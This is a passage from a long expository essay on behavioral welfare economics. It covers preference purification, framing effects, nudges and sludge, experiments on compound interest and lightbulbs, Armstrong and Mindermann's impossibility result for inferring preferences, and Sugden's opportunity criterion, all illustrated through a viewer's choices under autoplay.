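Bernheim and Rangel consider other ways to prune choices that don't require evidence of misperception. One is to keep choices that form a coherent pattern and discard isolated anomalies. For people with present bias, this could mean keeping decisions that settle a whole plan at once and dropping those made step by step. Under a standard budget, the best plan is then the one the person would choose in the first period.

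Excluding step-by-step decisions lets P* rank plans A and B from the earlier example, which it could not do when those decisions counted. Because the plans differ in the first period, a person can choose between them as complete plans only at the start, when she values A slightly more, so A ranks above B. The drawback is that the ranking depends entirely on what she would choose at the first moment, the only time when every plan is still open.

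Coherence works poorly as a general rule because any behavior is coherent if the analyst looks at a small enough part of it. Ana's choices are consistent within each of her three frames, so the rule gives no reason to discard one frame rather than another.

Keeping only the simplest choices can create a cycle in P*. People may understand a choice between two options better than a choice among thirty, which would favor keeping only the choices between pairs. For the man choosing among films, this rule would discard his choice from all three, the only choice that prevented a cycle.

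Bernheim and Rangel object to the alternative of following what a person usually chooses, because there is no obvious way to count. Anyone can inflate a count of frames by varying trivial details, and counting how often each frame occurs may give a different answer. Counting occurrences is especially awkward for judging influence. If Ana has autoplay on every night, her choices with autoplay outnumber the rest, and analysts would judge the app by choices it influenced. A rare frame can also be the best one for deciding, for instance if it alone presents the facts clearly.

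### Measuring comprehension separately

Misperception remains the best candidate for avoiding circularity, because an analyst can test whether people understand an option without first deciding whether it is good for them. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, tested this for financial decisions by asking people to value the same future payment under two descriptions. The complex version might offer the proceeds of 10 dollars invested for 36 days at 2% a day, compounded daily, while the simple version would offer 20 dollars in 36 days, which is almost the same amount. Participants weren't told that the offers matched.

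If a person understands compound interest, her two valuations should agree, however patient she is. A gap between them measures the cost of misunderstanding. Suppose she would pay 15 dollars today for the simple version but only 11 for the complex one. If the price is 12 dollars, she turns down the complex version and forgoes a gain of 3 dollars. The most she can lose at any price is the gap, 4 dollars. The researchers use the negative of this gap as their measure of *deliberative competence*.

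They used it to evaluate lessons on compound interest in two online experiments. In 2014, participants watched a narrated video based on a popular investment guide. In 2018, the lesson also included practice problems with automated feedback. Control groups received lessons on other financial topics. The main comparisons cover 215 people in the first experiment and 348 in the second.

| Average result | Video only: control | Video only: lesson | With practice: control | With practice: lesson |
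|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a compound-interest test | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Value today of a future dollar, complex version | 59 cents | 73 cents | 60 cents | 75 cents |
| Gap between the two valuations, per future dollar | 24.4 cents | 22.9 cents | 25.7 cents | 18.6 cents |

Only the lesson with practice clearly reduced the gap, by more than a quarter, though the two lessons were equally successful by the usual measures. Both raised test scores and the value people placed on compound interest, which most people underestimate. After the video alone, the change in the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The video had raised valuations generally, including among people who already valued compound interest correctly or too highly. In the 2022 journal version, Ambuehl and colleagues kept the central finding that only one of the two lessons reduces the average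 severity of errors.

The most useful part of the study for judging influence is its attempt to separate teaching from exhortation. Some participants in the first experiment saw a video with the introductory explanation and the rhetoric, including a remark attributed to Einstein about the power of compound interest, but without the rule for calculating how fast money doubles. Their valuations of the complex version rose to 78 cents, although their test scores improved only a little. Others, who saw the substance without the rhetoric, did much better on the test, but their valuations hardly changed. A change in behavior toward what experts recommend is therefore poor evidence of better understanding.

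The comprehension measure only partly avoids this problem. The average gap fell to 19.8 cents in the rhetoric-only group, a statistically significant improvement on the control group and a larger one than the full video produced. Most people had undervalued compound interest, so a message that only pushed valuations up could bring many of them closer to the right answer. The measure shows whether two valuations agree, and persuasion can sometimes make them agree without teaching people much.

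The test also assumes that the simple description gives a sound standard. Even with the simple description, people in the control groups valued a dollar in 72 days at only about 70 cents. They may have been present-biased, or doubted that the researchers would pay. Ambuehl and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions and for small stakes, biases like these multiply every measured loss by the same factor. If present bias halves the value of later payments (β = ½) and a person believes there is an 80% chance of payment, the measured loss is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of what it would be without those biases. Two lessons can still be compared, because both losses shrink in the same proportion. The lesson with practice also raised valuations of the simple version, by 7 to 8 cents, but it still reduced the gap substantially after a correction for this increase.

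A similar test for Ana would compare her choice under autoplay with her choice when someone tells her plainly how long she will watch and how tired she will be. She would have to make both choices in the evening, so that present bias doesn't also differ between them. If she stops at 60 minutes after the plain statement, that is evidence that autoplay obscured the consequences and a reason to prune the autoplay choice. If she still wants 120, her understanding was probably not the problem. A comprehension test can identify deception and confusion, but it cannot establish that a well-informed person gave in to temptation.

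### Letting people correct their own choices

Another way to look for mistakes is to show people their inconsistencies and see what they change. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They tested six axioms, or rules of rational choice. One of them, transitivity, requires a person who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C.

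Participants first decided, for each rule, whether to let the rule determine their choices or to choose for themselves. They then chose among lotteries that the researchers had selected to provoke violations of the rules. Finally, they saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

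About 85% of participants accepted a given axiom, although accepting one didn't make them any more likely to follow it. The researchers also offered deliberately unappealing opposites, such as a rule that picks C over A in the transitivity example. Only about 10% of participants accepted these, so most weren't agreeing with every rule they saw. Participants violated axioms they had accepted 468 times. They changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of these cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

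Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person revises it after seeing the conflict. The participants themselves set the standard, so nobody else has to judge which lottery is better for them. But the revision is also a choice in a new situation, so the regress argument applies to it too. Nielsen and Rehbeck give the revision more weight because people have strictly more information when they make it. As Bernheim and Rangel require, this reason does not itself rest on a choice, but it is only as strong as the claim that the information improved people's understanding.

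A follow-up gives some cause for doubt. The researchers repeated the exercise online with 500 people and one axiom, independence, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which of them a person prefers. Participants who had accepted the axiom and broken it changed their choices to fit in 31% of cases, the same rate as those who had accepted its opposite. People with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their choices than to drop the axiom. Some of the revisions may therefore reflect deference to whatever rule was shown. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) similarly describes the existing methods for studying revisions as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching".

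Ana's conflict also differs in that no axiom determines whether she should give up her morning plan or her evening's viewing. She could compare the two and revise either one. If the app ran this exercise, its designers would choose when to ask her and how to describe the conflict.

### Inferring preferences from choices across frames

Economists can sometimes learn more from conflicting choices by making assumptions about how frames affect them. Benkert and Netzer (2018), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, start with a model of how each frame distorts a person's choices. The analyst keeps every preference that could have produced the observed choices under that model, and recommends one frame over another only if it leads to choices that are at least as good under all of those preferences. This gives useful recommendations for only some models.

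Whether autoplay harmed or helped Ana depends heavily on the model. If autoplay makes long sessions look better than they are and the neutral evening question distorts nothing, then she prefers 60 minutes, and autoplay harmed her. If people instead underestimate their enjoyment until the next episode starts, and autoplay corrects this, then she prefers 120 minutes, and autoplay helped her. Her choices fit both models, so the analyst needs other evidence to decide between them.

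Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use a weaker assumption and study whole populations. They assume that people who choose the same option in every frame prefer it. If a frame also pushes people in only one direction, an analyst can work out how many choose consistently without seeing anyone choose twice.

Suppose an app randomly assigns its users to have autoplay on or off, and each user watches for either 60 or 120 minutes. With autoplay off, 20% watch for 120 minutes, and with it on, 55% do. If autoplay never leads anyone to watch less, then 20% would choose 120 minutes either way and 45% would choose 60 either way. Among these consistent users, 20 out of 65, or about 31%, prefer the longer session. The remaining 35% would watch for 120 minutes with autoplay on and 60 with it off. Across all users, the share who prefer 120 minutes could be anywhere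 from 20% to 55%, depending on what that 35% prefer.

To narrow the range, the analyst has to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. Assuming that the two are unrelated and applying the 31% to everyone would be risky here, because people who have no strong preference, or who find it hard to stop, may be the ones autoplay affects most. Ana is in the 35% whose choices autoplay changes, while the method gives its firmest answers about the users autoplay didn't influence.

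## Debiased and reflective preferences

Autoplay changes what Ana chooses, and comparing her choices across frames doesn't show which choice serves her best. Economists often ask instead what she would choose if she made no errors, and they call the answer a *debiased* or *purified preference*. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (Sugden, 2015) describes the assumption behind this approach, which is that people have latent preferences that don't depend on context, and that psychological factors distort those preferences when people choose.

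The best-known statement of the standard comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*, which defends policies that steer people without removing options and aim to make them better off "as judged by themselves". *Foundations of Libertarian Paternalism* (Hands 2018) quotes their claim that people make bad decisions they would have avoided with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This list combines several corrections, and in Ana's case complete information and complete self-control support different choices about her evening.

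### Correcting beliefs, self-control or everything

In the earlier example, going from 30 to 60 minutes gives Ana 4 units of enjoyment tonight and 6 of tiredness tomorrow, and the last hour, from 60 to 120, gives her 3 and 9. In the evening, her present bias (β = ½) halves the weight she gives to tiredness. If she loses track of time under autoplay and expects the last hour to add only 4 units of tiredness, it seems worth 3 − ½(4) = +1, so she stays. If someone tells her the truth, it seems worth 3 − ½(9) = −1.5, and she stops at 60. Correcting her beliefs rules out 120 minutes but leaves her preference for 60 over 30, which did not depend on a false belief.

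Correcting Ana's self-control problem means setting β to 1, which economists call the *long-run criterion*. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge welfare this way in their work on procrastination. The first extension is then worth 4 − 6 = −2 and the last hour 3 − 9 = −6, so 30 minutes is best. This matches Ana's morning ranking, which β doesn't affect. The criterion also ranks options that the unambiguous choice relation P* leaves unranked, such as the two three-period plans, where plan A scores 6 + 0 + 8 = 14 and plan B scores 8 + 2 + 1 = 11.

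The argument for the long-run criterion is that people give extra weight to whichever moment is present. On any earlier day, Ana would give tonight no special weight over tomorrow, so only tonight's self disagrees. But tonight's self is also the only one who experiences the evening, and when she plans in the morning, Ana may underestimate how much she will need it. Present bias is not a false belief, so information alone will not reduce her 60 minutes to 30.

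Several philosophers and economists have proposed a more demanding correction, based on what a person would want if she had all the relevant facts and reflected on them well. John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Richard Brandt used the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want.

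Railton's change matters for Ana because a version of her who knew how every episode ended would enjoy no suspense and might not want to watch at all. That version could still advise the real Ana, who doesn't know the endings, to watch for an hour. Reflection might also lead Ana to disown her evening impatience or to decide that her morning plans are too strict. Her *reflective preference* is what she endorses after such deliberation, including deliberation about her own motives. It could be for 30 minutes or 60, and nobody can tell which from her choices so far.

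### Informed buyers as the benchmark

Corrected beliefs are the easiest of these standards to measure. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, used them to judge US efficiency standards that ruled out traditional incandescent lightbulbs. Many advocates argued that the ban protected buyers who overlooked running costs. A compact fluorescent bulb (CFL) uses a quarter of the electricity of an incandescent and lasts about eight times as long, yet in 2010 only 28% of the home sockets that could hold a CFL had one. Buyers might not have known about the savings, or they might have disliked the bulbs.

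The researchers ran an experiment with 1,533 people from a nationally representative online panel. Each participant had 10 dollars to spend and made 15 choices between one CFL and a pack of four incandescents, with the CFL's price ranging from 10 dollars more than the pack's to 10 dollars less. Participants then read two screens of information and made the same 15 choices again. The researchers carried out one of the 30 choices at random, so participants had a reason to choose as they would in a shop.

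The treatment group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a CFL, including electricity. A quiz checked that participants understood the difference. Some also read about two drawbacks of CFLs, their mercury content and warm-up time. The control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings.

The cost information raised the average amount people would pay for the CFL, relative to the incandescents, by $2.30. At equal prices, the CFL's market share rose by about 12 percentage points, to 77%. Those who had read about the drawbacks responded about as strongly as the others, which is evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers.

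To derive a policy from these results, Allcott and Taubinsky assume that a buyer's true relative value for the CFL is v, that a bias lowers what she will pay for it to v − b, and that she buys when this amount exceeds the price difference. If the information is a *pure nudge*, meaning that it removes the bias and does nothing else, it changes what she will pay by b. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, the uninformed choices are suspect, and the analyst deletes them where they differ from the informed choices.

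A person who switches because of a subsidy then gives up a bulb she thinks she prefers but gains a benefit she had overlooked. The table applies this to successive increases in the CFL subsidy, and the last row covers the step from a 10-dollar subsidy to a ban on incandescents.

| Increase in subsidy | Share of buyers who switch | Loss as they see it | Average bias | Net effect per package sold |
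|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | 12.6% | $0.50 | $2.11 | +$0.20 |
| $1 to $2 | 5.2% | $1.50 | $2.16 | +$0.03 |
| $2 to $3 | 2.8% | $2.50 | $3.41 | +$0.03 |
| $3 to $4 | 3.0% | $3.50 | $1.77 | −$0.05 |
| $10 to a ban | 4.3% | $15.00 | $1.77 | −$0.57 |

The best subsidy is 3 dollars, which makes buyers better off by 26 cents per package on average. A ban makes them worse off by 44 cents, mostly because of the 4.3% who refused the CFL even when it was 10 dollars cheaper. The experiment couldn't measure how strongly they disliked it, so the researchers assumed 15 dollars, based on what participants reported. Even at 10 dollars, the lowest figure consistent with their choices, the ban would make buyers worse off by about 22 cents per package if the estimated bias stayed the same.

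The design also avoids the common shortcut of estimating bias as the price cut that would have led as many people to switch as the information did. Around equal prices, that price cut is 94 cents, less than half the measured bias of $2.11, because counting the people who switch doesn't show how far each person's valuation moved. With the shortcut, the best subsidy would seem to be only $1, and the ban would seem to cost 79 cents.

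Allcott and Taubinsky regard the pure-nudge assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach. In a survey after the experiment, only about 30% of the treatment group gave roughly the right figure for the electricity savings, so many of the "informed" buyers may not have been well informed. Scaling up the bias to match the people who answered correctly halves the loss from the ban, to 22 cents. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned information and subsidies to shoppers at a home improvement retailer and found no statistically significant effect of information on the CFL's market share. That suggests a smaller bias in shops, though the information may also have been less effective in a busy store.

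Some people read that a CFL would save 40 dollars and still valued it within a few dollars of the incandescents, and their choices are harder to interpret. The share of the treatment group in that range was around 38 percentage points higher than the rest of the demand curve would predict. These people may have expected to break or discard the bulb long before eight years were up, in which case they made no mistake. Or they may have underweighted savings that arrive in many small amounts, an error that information might not correct. In a rough calculation that treats the excess as error, the best subsidy rises to 8 dollars and the ban makes buyers *better* off by 1.22 dollars per package. Both calculations use the same informed choices, so the case for a ban depends on which of those choices count as mistaken.

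### Many errors, one pattern of behavior

The same difficulty arises for Ana even if an analyst knows every choice she would make. Suppose the analyst accepts that the two extensions add 6 and 9 units to her tiredness, but considers three accounts of how much she enjoys them and where she makes mistakes.

| True enjoyment of the two extensions | Her errors | Best session |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | Counts half the tiredness in the neutral evening and a quarter of it under autoplay | 30 minutes |
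| 8 and 6 | Counts half the enjoyment in the morning and half the tiredness under autoplay | 60 minutes |
| 16 and 12 | Counts a quarter of the enjoyment in the morning and half of it in the neutral evening | 120 minutes |

All three accounts predict the same choices in every frame. In the neutral evening, for instance, the first extension seems worth 4 − 3 = 1 on the first account and 8 − 6 = 2 on the other two, so she takes it. The last hour seems worth 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 on the first account and 6 − 9 = −3 on the other two, so she declines it. Changing the account only rescales the value she sees. The long-run criterion is right if the first account is true, but her choices cannot show that the account is true.

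Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from her behavior. In their model, a *reward function* R describes what a person wants, a *planner* p turns wants into behavior, errors included, and a *policy* π lists what she does in every situation. A pair fits the person if

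$$p(R)=\pi .$$

Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the person wants. More observation doesn't help, since the observer in the model already knows π completely.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but when they infer a person's preferences from her behavior, that rule favors absurd accounts. One is that she wants nothing and acts mechanically. Another is that at each moment she does exactly what she wants, so she never errs. A third is that she wants to avoid everything she does and fails every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, these accounts take barely more code than a description of the behavior itself. They argue, without a full proof, that a sensible account takes more because it has to specify which biases people have and how strong each one is.

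Simplicity also cannot tell a person's goals from their exact opposite. Define −p as the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi ,$$

so a person who pursues R with certain errors behaves just like one who wants the reverse and errs in the reverse way. In a poker example, Alice holds strong cards and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging by his confident manner that he holds the better hand.

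An observer therefore has to make assumptions about what people want or how they err, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. Because the result is a theorem about what behavior can reveal, it also applies to more powerful learning systems. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have shown that a modest assumption can be enough to identify a mistake. Suppose a man always bets on tails after a fair coin has landed heads several times in a row, even when a bet on heads would pay slightly more. If he cares only about money, he must mistakenly think tails is more likely. That assumption is plausible for bets, but it is much harder to find one that would settle how much Ana should enjoy an evening.

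Armstrong and Mindermann also extend their model to manipulation. They propose that a system *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behavior leads to high *regret*, a large shortfall from the best she could have got. At 120 minutes, Ana's regret is 8 units on the first account, 3 on the second and zero on the third. The definition also has no natural baseline, so a system that leaves an irrational person alone counts as overriding her, while one that takes control and chooses well does not. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination.

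### The inner rational agent

Preference purification treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what people would have preferred had they reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that psychology gives no support to this approach, so it may not help if behavior cannot identify the purified preference.

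This reconstruction works only if correct reasoning would lead a person to one coherent set of preferences. According to Infante and colleagues, economists who assume this picture a person as an inner agent, who reasons flawlessly and already has coherent preferences, inside a psychological shell that keeps the agent from acting on them. But psychology describes how people come to want things through processes such as attention, memory and mood, and it gives no reason to expect a second set of preferences underneath. Without those processes, Ana may have no preference about evenings.

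The critique is strongest when the supposed error is not an error of reasoning. Someone who thinks incandescents cost 20 dollars to run, when they cost 48, is making a mistake that anyone can correct without knowing her tastes. But Ana would not reason any better by giving less weight to a pleasant evening. Appealing to "complete self-control" doesn't settle which of her desires is really hers, either. Thaler and Sunstein call the perfectly rational people of economic theory Econs and the rest of us Humans. Hands reports that Sugden objects to this because their Human is just a "faulty Econ".

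The philosopher Daniel Hausman separated three claims in the critique and questioned each, in a comment to which *"On the Econ within"* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden 2016) replied. One claim is that attributing purified preferences to people has no basis in psychology. A defender can answer that a purified preference needn't already exist inside a person. "Ana would stop at 60 if she knew the time" describes what she would do with that information, and it may be true even though no inner Ana prefers 60. Coherence could likewise be a standard for judging a set of preferences, even if there is no flawless reasoner to produce it.

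Another claim is that economists have little evidence of what purified preferences are. That seems right about Ana's self-control but too strong about lightbulbs, where researchers gave people the missing facts and watched them choose again. Even there, an informed person's valuation may depend on other frames. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for chocolate and wine. The remaining claim would replace the standard rather than repair it, because policy would then aim to help people make choices, whatever their preferences, instead of satisfying purified ones.

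Bernheim avoids this problem by letting the analyst overrule only people's judgments about means, as when Norma mistakes pears for bananas, and not their judgments about what they ultimately care about. He thinks people construct those judgments as they choose, so he doesn't need to assume an inner agent with a complete ranking. But if Ana understands both options, his approach leaves 30 and 60 minutes unranked, and purification was supposed to settle that comparison.

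The list of errors is so flexible that writers are strongly tempted to claim more than the evidence supports. Hands notes that writers on nudges often start with results that seem obviously good, such as better health or more saving, and then look for principles to justify them.

### Debiasing attitudes to risk

Choices between gambles appear to offer a better chance, because economists have a detailed theory of how people depart from the rational standard. Many take that standard to be *expected utility theory*, on which a person ranks gambles by adding up the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Cumulative prospect theory* describes what people often do instead. They see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses extra weight, and transform the probabilities before using them.

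Some economists therefore propose purifying risky choices by fitting prospect theory to a person's behavior, keeping the basic utility function it yields, and discarding the weights on losses and probabilities. They then use that utility function in an expected utility calculation to derive the preferences she should have had. Thoma (2023) explains in *Merely Means Paternalist?* that this approach is appealing because the utility function seems to measure how much the person values each outcome, so the analyst appears to respect her goals and correct only how she pursues them.

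Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that expected utility is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people accurately, but she doubts that the analyst has isolated the person's goals. Two people can make identical choices and receive the same utility function, although one cares only about how much money she ends up with and the other cares about avoiding losses as such. Discarding the weight on losses corrects a possible bias in the first person but removes one of the second person's goals. A few studies have found that utilities measured with prospect theory match people's direct reports of how strongly they prefer outcomes. Thoma finds this somewhat encouraging for the method, but the evidence is sparse and covers only a narrow range of gambles.

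Her main objection would stand even if the utility function were a perfect measure of value. Her example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, however many he has had. Offered 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100, he takes the 47. He would be indifferent if the certain offer were 45. His cousin values cookies in the same way but prefers the gamble, and would be indifferent only if the certain offer were 50. They have the same goal but different attitudes to risk, and neither seems irrational. Both can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, provided that the Cookie Monster's utility function curves to reflect his caution as well as how much he values cookies.

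Imagine a third cookie lover who also values all cookies equally, but who is cautious because he gives the even chance a weight of 0.45. The gamble is worth 0.45 × 100 = 45 to him, so he takes the 47. Across other gambles, his weighting will violate expected utility theory. An analyst who debiases him by replacing 0.45 with 0.5 values the gamble at 50 and chooses it on his behalf. This removes his inconsistency, but it also removes all his caution, although the theory doesn't require that. In effect, the correction imposes *risk neutrality*, the policy of maximizing average value regardless of the spread.

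Thoma instead proposes using the expected utility model that departs least from the person's actual choices. If utility rises with the number of cookies raised to the power 0.87, for example, the cookie lover is indifferent between the gamble and about 45 cookies, as before, and keeps his 47. This makes him consistent and overrules him less than the original method does. A defender of that method could insist that a weight of 0.45 is a misperception of the odds, like a wrong belief about electricity costs. Thoma accepts that some weighting may be misperception but thinks it unlikely that all of it is, because people's attitudes to risk differ so widely. One would have to ask people how much caution they would keep after fixing the inconsistency.

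### What a fully informed person could tell us

In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that the idea of a fully informed person has problems. Their objection applies to asking Ana what she prefers after she has learned and considered everything relevant, even though this approach seems to avoid guessing which of her tendencies are errors.

Sobel's worry is about the information needed to compare two ways of living. A person has to know what each is like from the inside, which a list of facts won't convey. But living one way changes how the other feels. Someone who has spent years with no screens in the evening will not experience a night of television as a habitual viewer does, and the habitual viewer cannot know the calm of someone who never thinks about television. If the idealized Ana tries the lives one after another, her verdict may depend on the order. If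 she forgets each life before starting the next, she needs some way to bring the memories together at the end, and it is unclear how she would weigh them.

Rosati worries that the real Ana might have no more reason to follow her idealized self's advice than a stranger's, because taking in so much information would require capacities that no human has and could transform her character. One could keep the idealized Ana similar to the real one by holding some of her traits constant, such as her patience. But her traits affect how she responds to what she learns, so whoever chooses which ones to keep has already partly decided between 30 minutes and 60.

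These objections are weaker when the added information is modest. Telling a shopper the running cost of a bulb doesn't turn her into someone else, and she can confirm afterwards that the information mattered to her. For larger questions, real deliberation is a poor substitute for ideal deliberation, because its outcome depends partly on how it is conducted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. They also cite a study in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after researchers argued for one of the answers.

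## Opportunity in place of preference

Ana's answer about her evenings depends on when and how someone asks her, and deliberation may not change that. The economist Robert Sugden would judge her situation by what she is able to get instead of ranking her evenings by her preferences. *The opportunity criterion* (2004) starts from the intuition that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. Sugden developed the idea into a defence of markets in *The Community of Advantage* (2018).

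### The criterion for one person

Let O be the set of things a person could get now, and O′ the set she could get after some change. By the *opportunity criterion*, the change serves her interests if

$$O\subsetneq O',$$

that is, if she keeps every option she had and gains at least one. A change that only takes options away goes against her interests. If she gains some options and loses others, the criterion gives no answer, as Thoma (2021) notes in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*.

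The comparison doesn't require coherent preferences because it doesn't depend on what Ana chooses. Whatever she turns out to want tonight, if the smaller set offers it, so does the larger one. Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* stops ranking two options when she reverses her choice between them, but no reversal can affect whether one set contains another. Bernheim suspected that Sugden's approach would leave as much undecided as P* does. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden replies that the inconsistencies that leave options unranked under P* have no counterpart in his model.

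Sugden compares the criterion to choosing a pension at the age of 30. A larger pension is better than a smaller one, and you don't need to know whether at 80 you will want to pay for a cruise, dementia care or a home for stray dogs. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he attributes this attitude to a *responsible agent*, who regards her future preferences as her own even if she can't predict them and wouldn't choose them now. She leaves the decision to her later self, and she may deliberate when the time comes or cultivate new tastes in the meantime.

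### Advice to citizens

Economists usually write as if advising a planner who wants to make people better off, whereas Sugden addresses citizens who are considering what rules to agree on for their mutual benefit. He calls this approach *contractarian*. He tries to give Ana a reason to want rules that leave her more options, without trying to show that her choices are wise. Sunstein objects that the kind of life people are able to have matters most. Sugden answers that this is a question for a moral observer, and that a financial adviser can recommend a larger pension without judging how the client will spend it.

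The comparison with pensions is weakest when someone designs the menu to influence the choice. A larger pension doesn't usually interfere with how a retiree decides to spend it, but autoplay changes what Ana picks from the same three options.

In *Sugden's community of advantage*, Geoffrey Brennan and Hartmut Kliemt object that without substantive assumptions, Sugden must either take up the observer's viewpoint himself or rely on norms of mutual respect that are not open to negotiation. Sugden accepts that he is advising people as market participants, though they may want different things as voters. The residents of a small town might vote to protect its traditional shops and still drive to the hypermarket. He doesn't claim that either preference has more authority.

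### What competitive markets provide

*Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) extends the criterion to a whole economy. In its model, people start with some goods and money and can choose from the trades a trading institution offers them. A reallocation is *feasible* if some people give up whatever others gain. A trade is *dominated* for a person if she could have ended up with the same goods and more money.

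The economy satisfies the criterion if the trades people choose are compatible and every feasible reallocation either was open to them or includes a dominated trade for somebody. People then have the chance to make any feasible combination of trades that they might all have wanted.

Sugden proves that every competitive equilibrium passes this test. Suppose anyone can buy or sell films at 3 dollars each. Ana could sell a neighbor two films for 6 dollars, but both can already make that trade on the market. If she gets only 5, her trade is dominated, because she could have sold the films on the market for 6. If she gets 7, the neighbor's trade is dominated, because he could have bought them there for 6.

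The market values of everyone's net trades in a feasible reallocation add up to zero. Either each person's net trade is worth exactly zero, so everyone could have made their trade at market prices, or somebody's is worth less than zero, and that person could have had the difference in cash. The same argument applies to any smaller group trading among themselves. Sugden calls the requirement for all such groups the Strong Opportunity Criterion. He proves that as an economy grows by adding copies of its members, only competitive equilibrium arrangements still satisfy it.

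Like Bernheim and Rangel's result about markets, the theorem would hold even if sellers tempted or confused every customer, as long as prices cleared the market. It concerns what people can achieve together and doesn't address distribution, so it allows one person's options to shrink. For example, Sugden counts removing the barriers between two economies as an increase in their people's collective opportunity, even if the new prices leave some individuals with fewer options.

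### Autoplay, hidden buttons and small print

Ana can still choose any of the three session lengths when autoplay is on, so by the opportunity criterion she loses nothing. If she can switch autoplay on and off, she gains an option. She also has no complaint about her autonomy if she defines it, as Sugden does, as a person's own sense of being in control of her actions. Nearly all the participants in the Netflix experiment felt in control of their viewing.

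The criterion is more useful against *sludge*, meaning friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want. Suppose Ana used to be able to cancel her subscription online in a minute, but the company now requires a 40-minute phone call. She can still cancel, but not without giving up the 40 minutes. An analyst who treats free time as Sugden treats money, as something always good to have, can count this as a loss without knowing whether Ana wants to cancel.

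A hidden stop button is a harder case. If Ana has to search for it, the search takes time, as the phone call does. But if she never suspects that the button exists, she loses the short session only because she doesn't know about the button. Bernheim and Rangel would say that she could still have stopped after 30 minutes. To call this a loss of opportunity, we have to judge what she could reasonably have known.

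Confusing contracts raise the same problem, since a customer who misses an unfavorable clause was free to read it. Sugden allows for regulation here, provided that the people liable to make an error acknowledge it. Most consumers would probably admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, and they could then reasonably approve of a regulator that makes firms display the most important clauses prominently. But Sugden rejects the same argument for fuel-economy rules, which Sunstein defends on the ground that car buyers neglect running costs even when a label states them. A contractarian case for the rules would require the buyers themselves to believe this.

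This brings judgments about error back in, although the person who makes the error also has to recognize it. If Ana accepts that she loses track of time, she can support a rule that makes the app display a clock. If she denies it, Sugden has no argument to offer her, however good the evidence. People who don't realize that a firm is confusing them therefore get the least protection. A regulator who decides which clauses are most important also has to judge what matters to customers.

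Sugden is especially reluctant to infer error from ignorance of a theory. He criticizes the compound-interest experiments of Ambuehl and colleagues, who trusted people's valuations of an investment more when the description stated the final payment than when it gave only the rate of return. He compares the two descriptions to two languages, neither more correct than the other. However, his own comparison with pensions supports stating the payment, because if what matters is how much a person will be able to spend, she has to calculate that amount when given only a rate of return.

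### Commitment and the number of options

Many people want to limit their later options. In the morning, Ana plans to stop using the app after 30 minutes, and she would gladly accept a lock that closes it then. By the opportunity criterion, the lock only takes options away.

The economist Christian Schubert made this a central objection to Sugden's work. He argued that people can legitimately want to constrain themselves to make their lives more coherent, avoid an excess of choice or guard against passing emotions. Sugden replies that the question for public policy is whether to enforce such constraints. In a competitive market, Ana can buy a lock, but she can also buy a way to break it when she changes her mind. An effective lock could therefore require a ban on some voluntary trades. Sugden accepts that some people would choose such constraints, for example against addictive products, and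 that the criterion may need amending for these cases. But he regards them as exceptional, and is puzzled that critics give them so much attention when most inconsistent choices have nothing to do with self-control.

That is a fair defence of the criterion as a general standard for economic policy, but it is much weaker when the criterion is used to test influence, because a company that profits from long sessions on its app has a reason to seek out the moments when people find it hard to stop. In his later reply to critics, Sugden concedes that his book was perhaps too casual in doubting how often people recognize self-control problems in themselves, and that it overlooked a way in which one person's options can affect others directly. For example, a new hypermarket might change its customers' tastes, and those tastes might then spread to residents who never shop there.

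The evidence that people suffer from too much choice in general is weaker. Schubert cites a well-known experiment in which shoppers offered 24 jams to taste were less likely to buy one than shoppers offered six. Sugden points out that later research has not replicated it, and that Walmart and Amazon succeed by offering enormous ranges of products.

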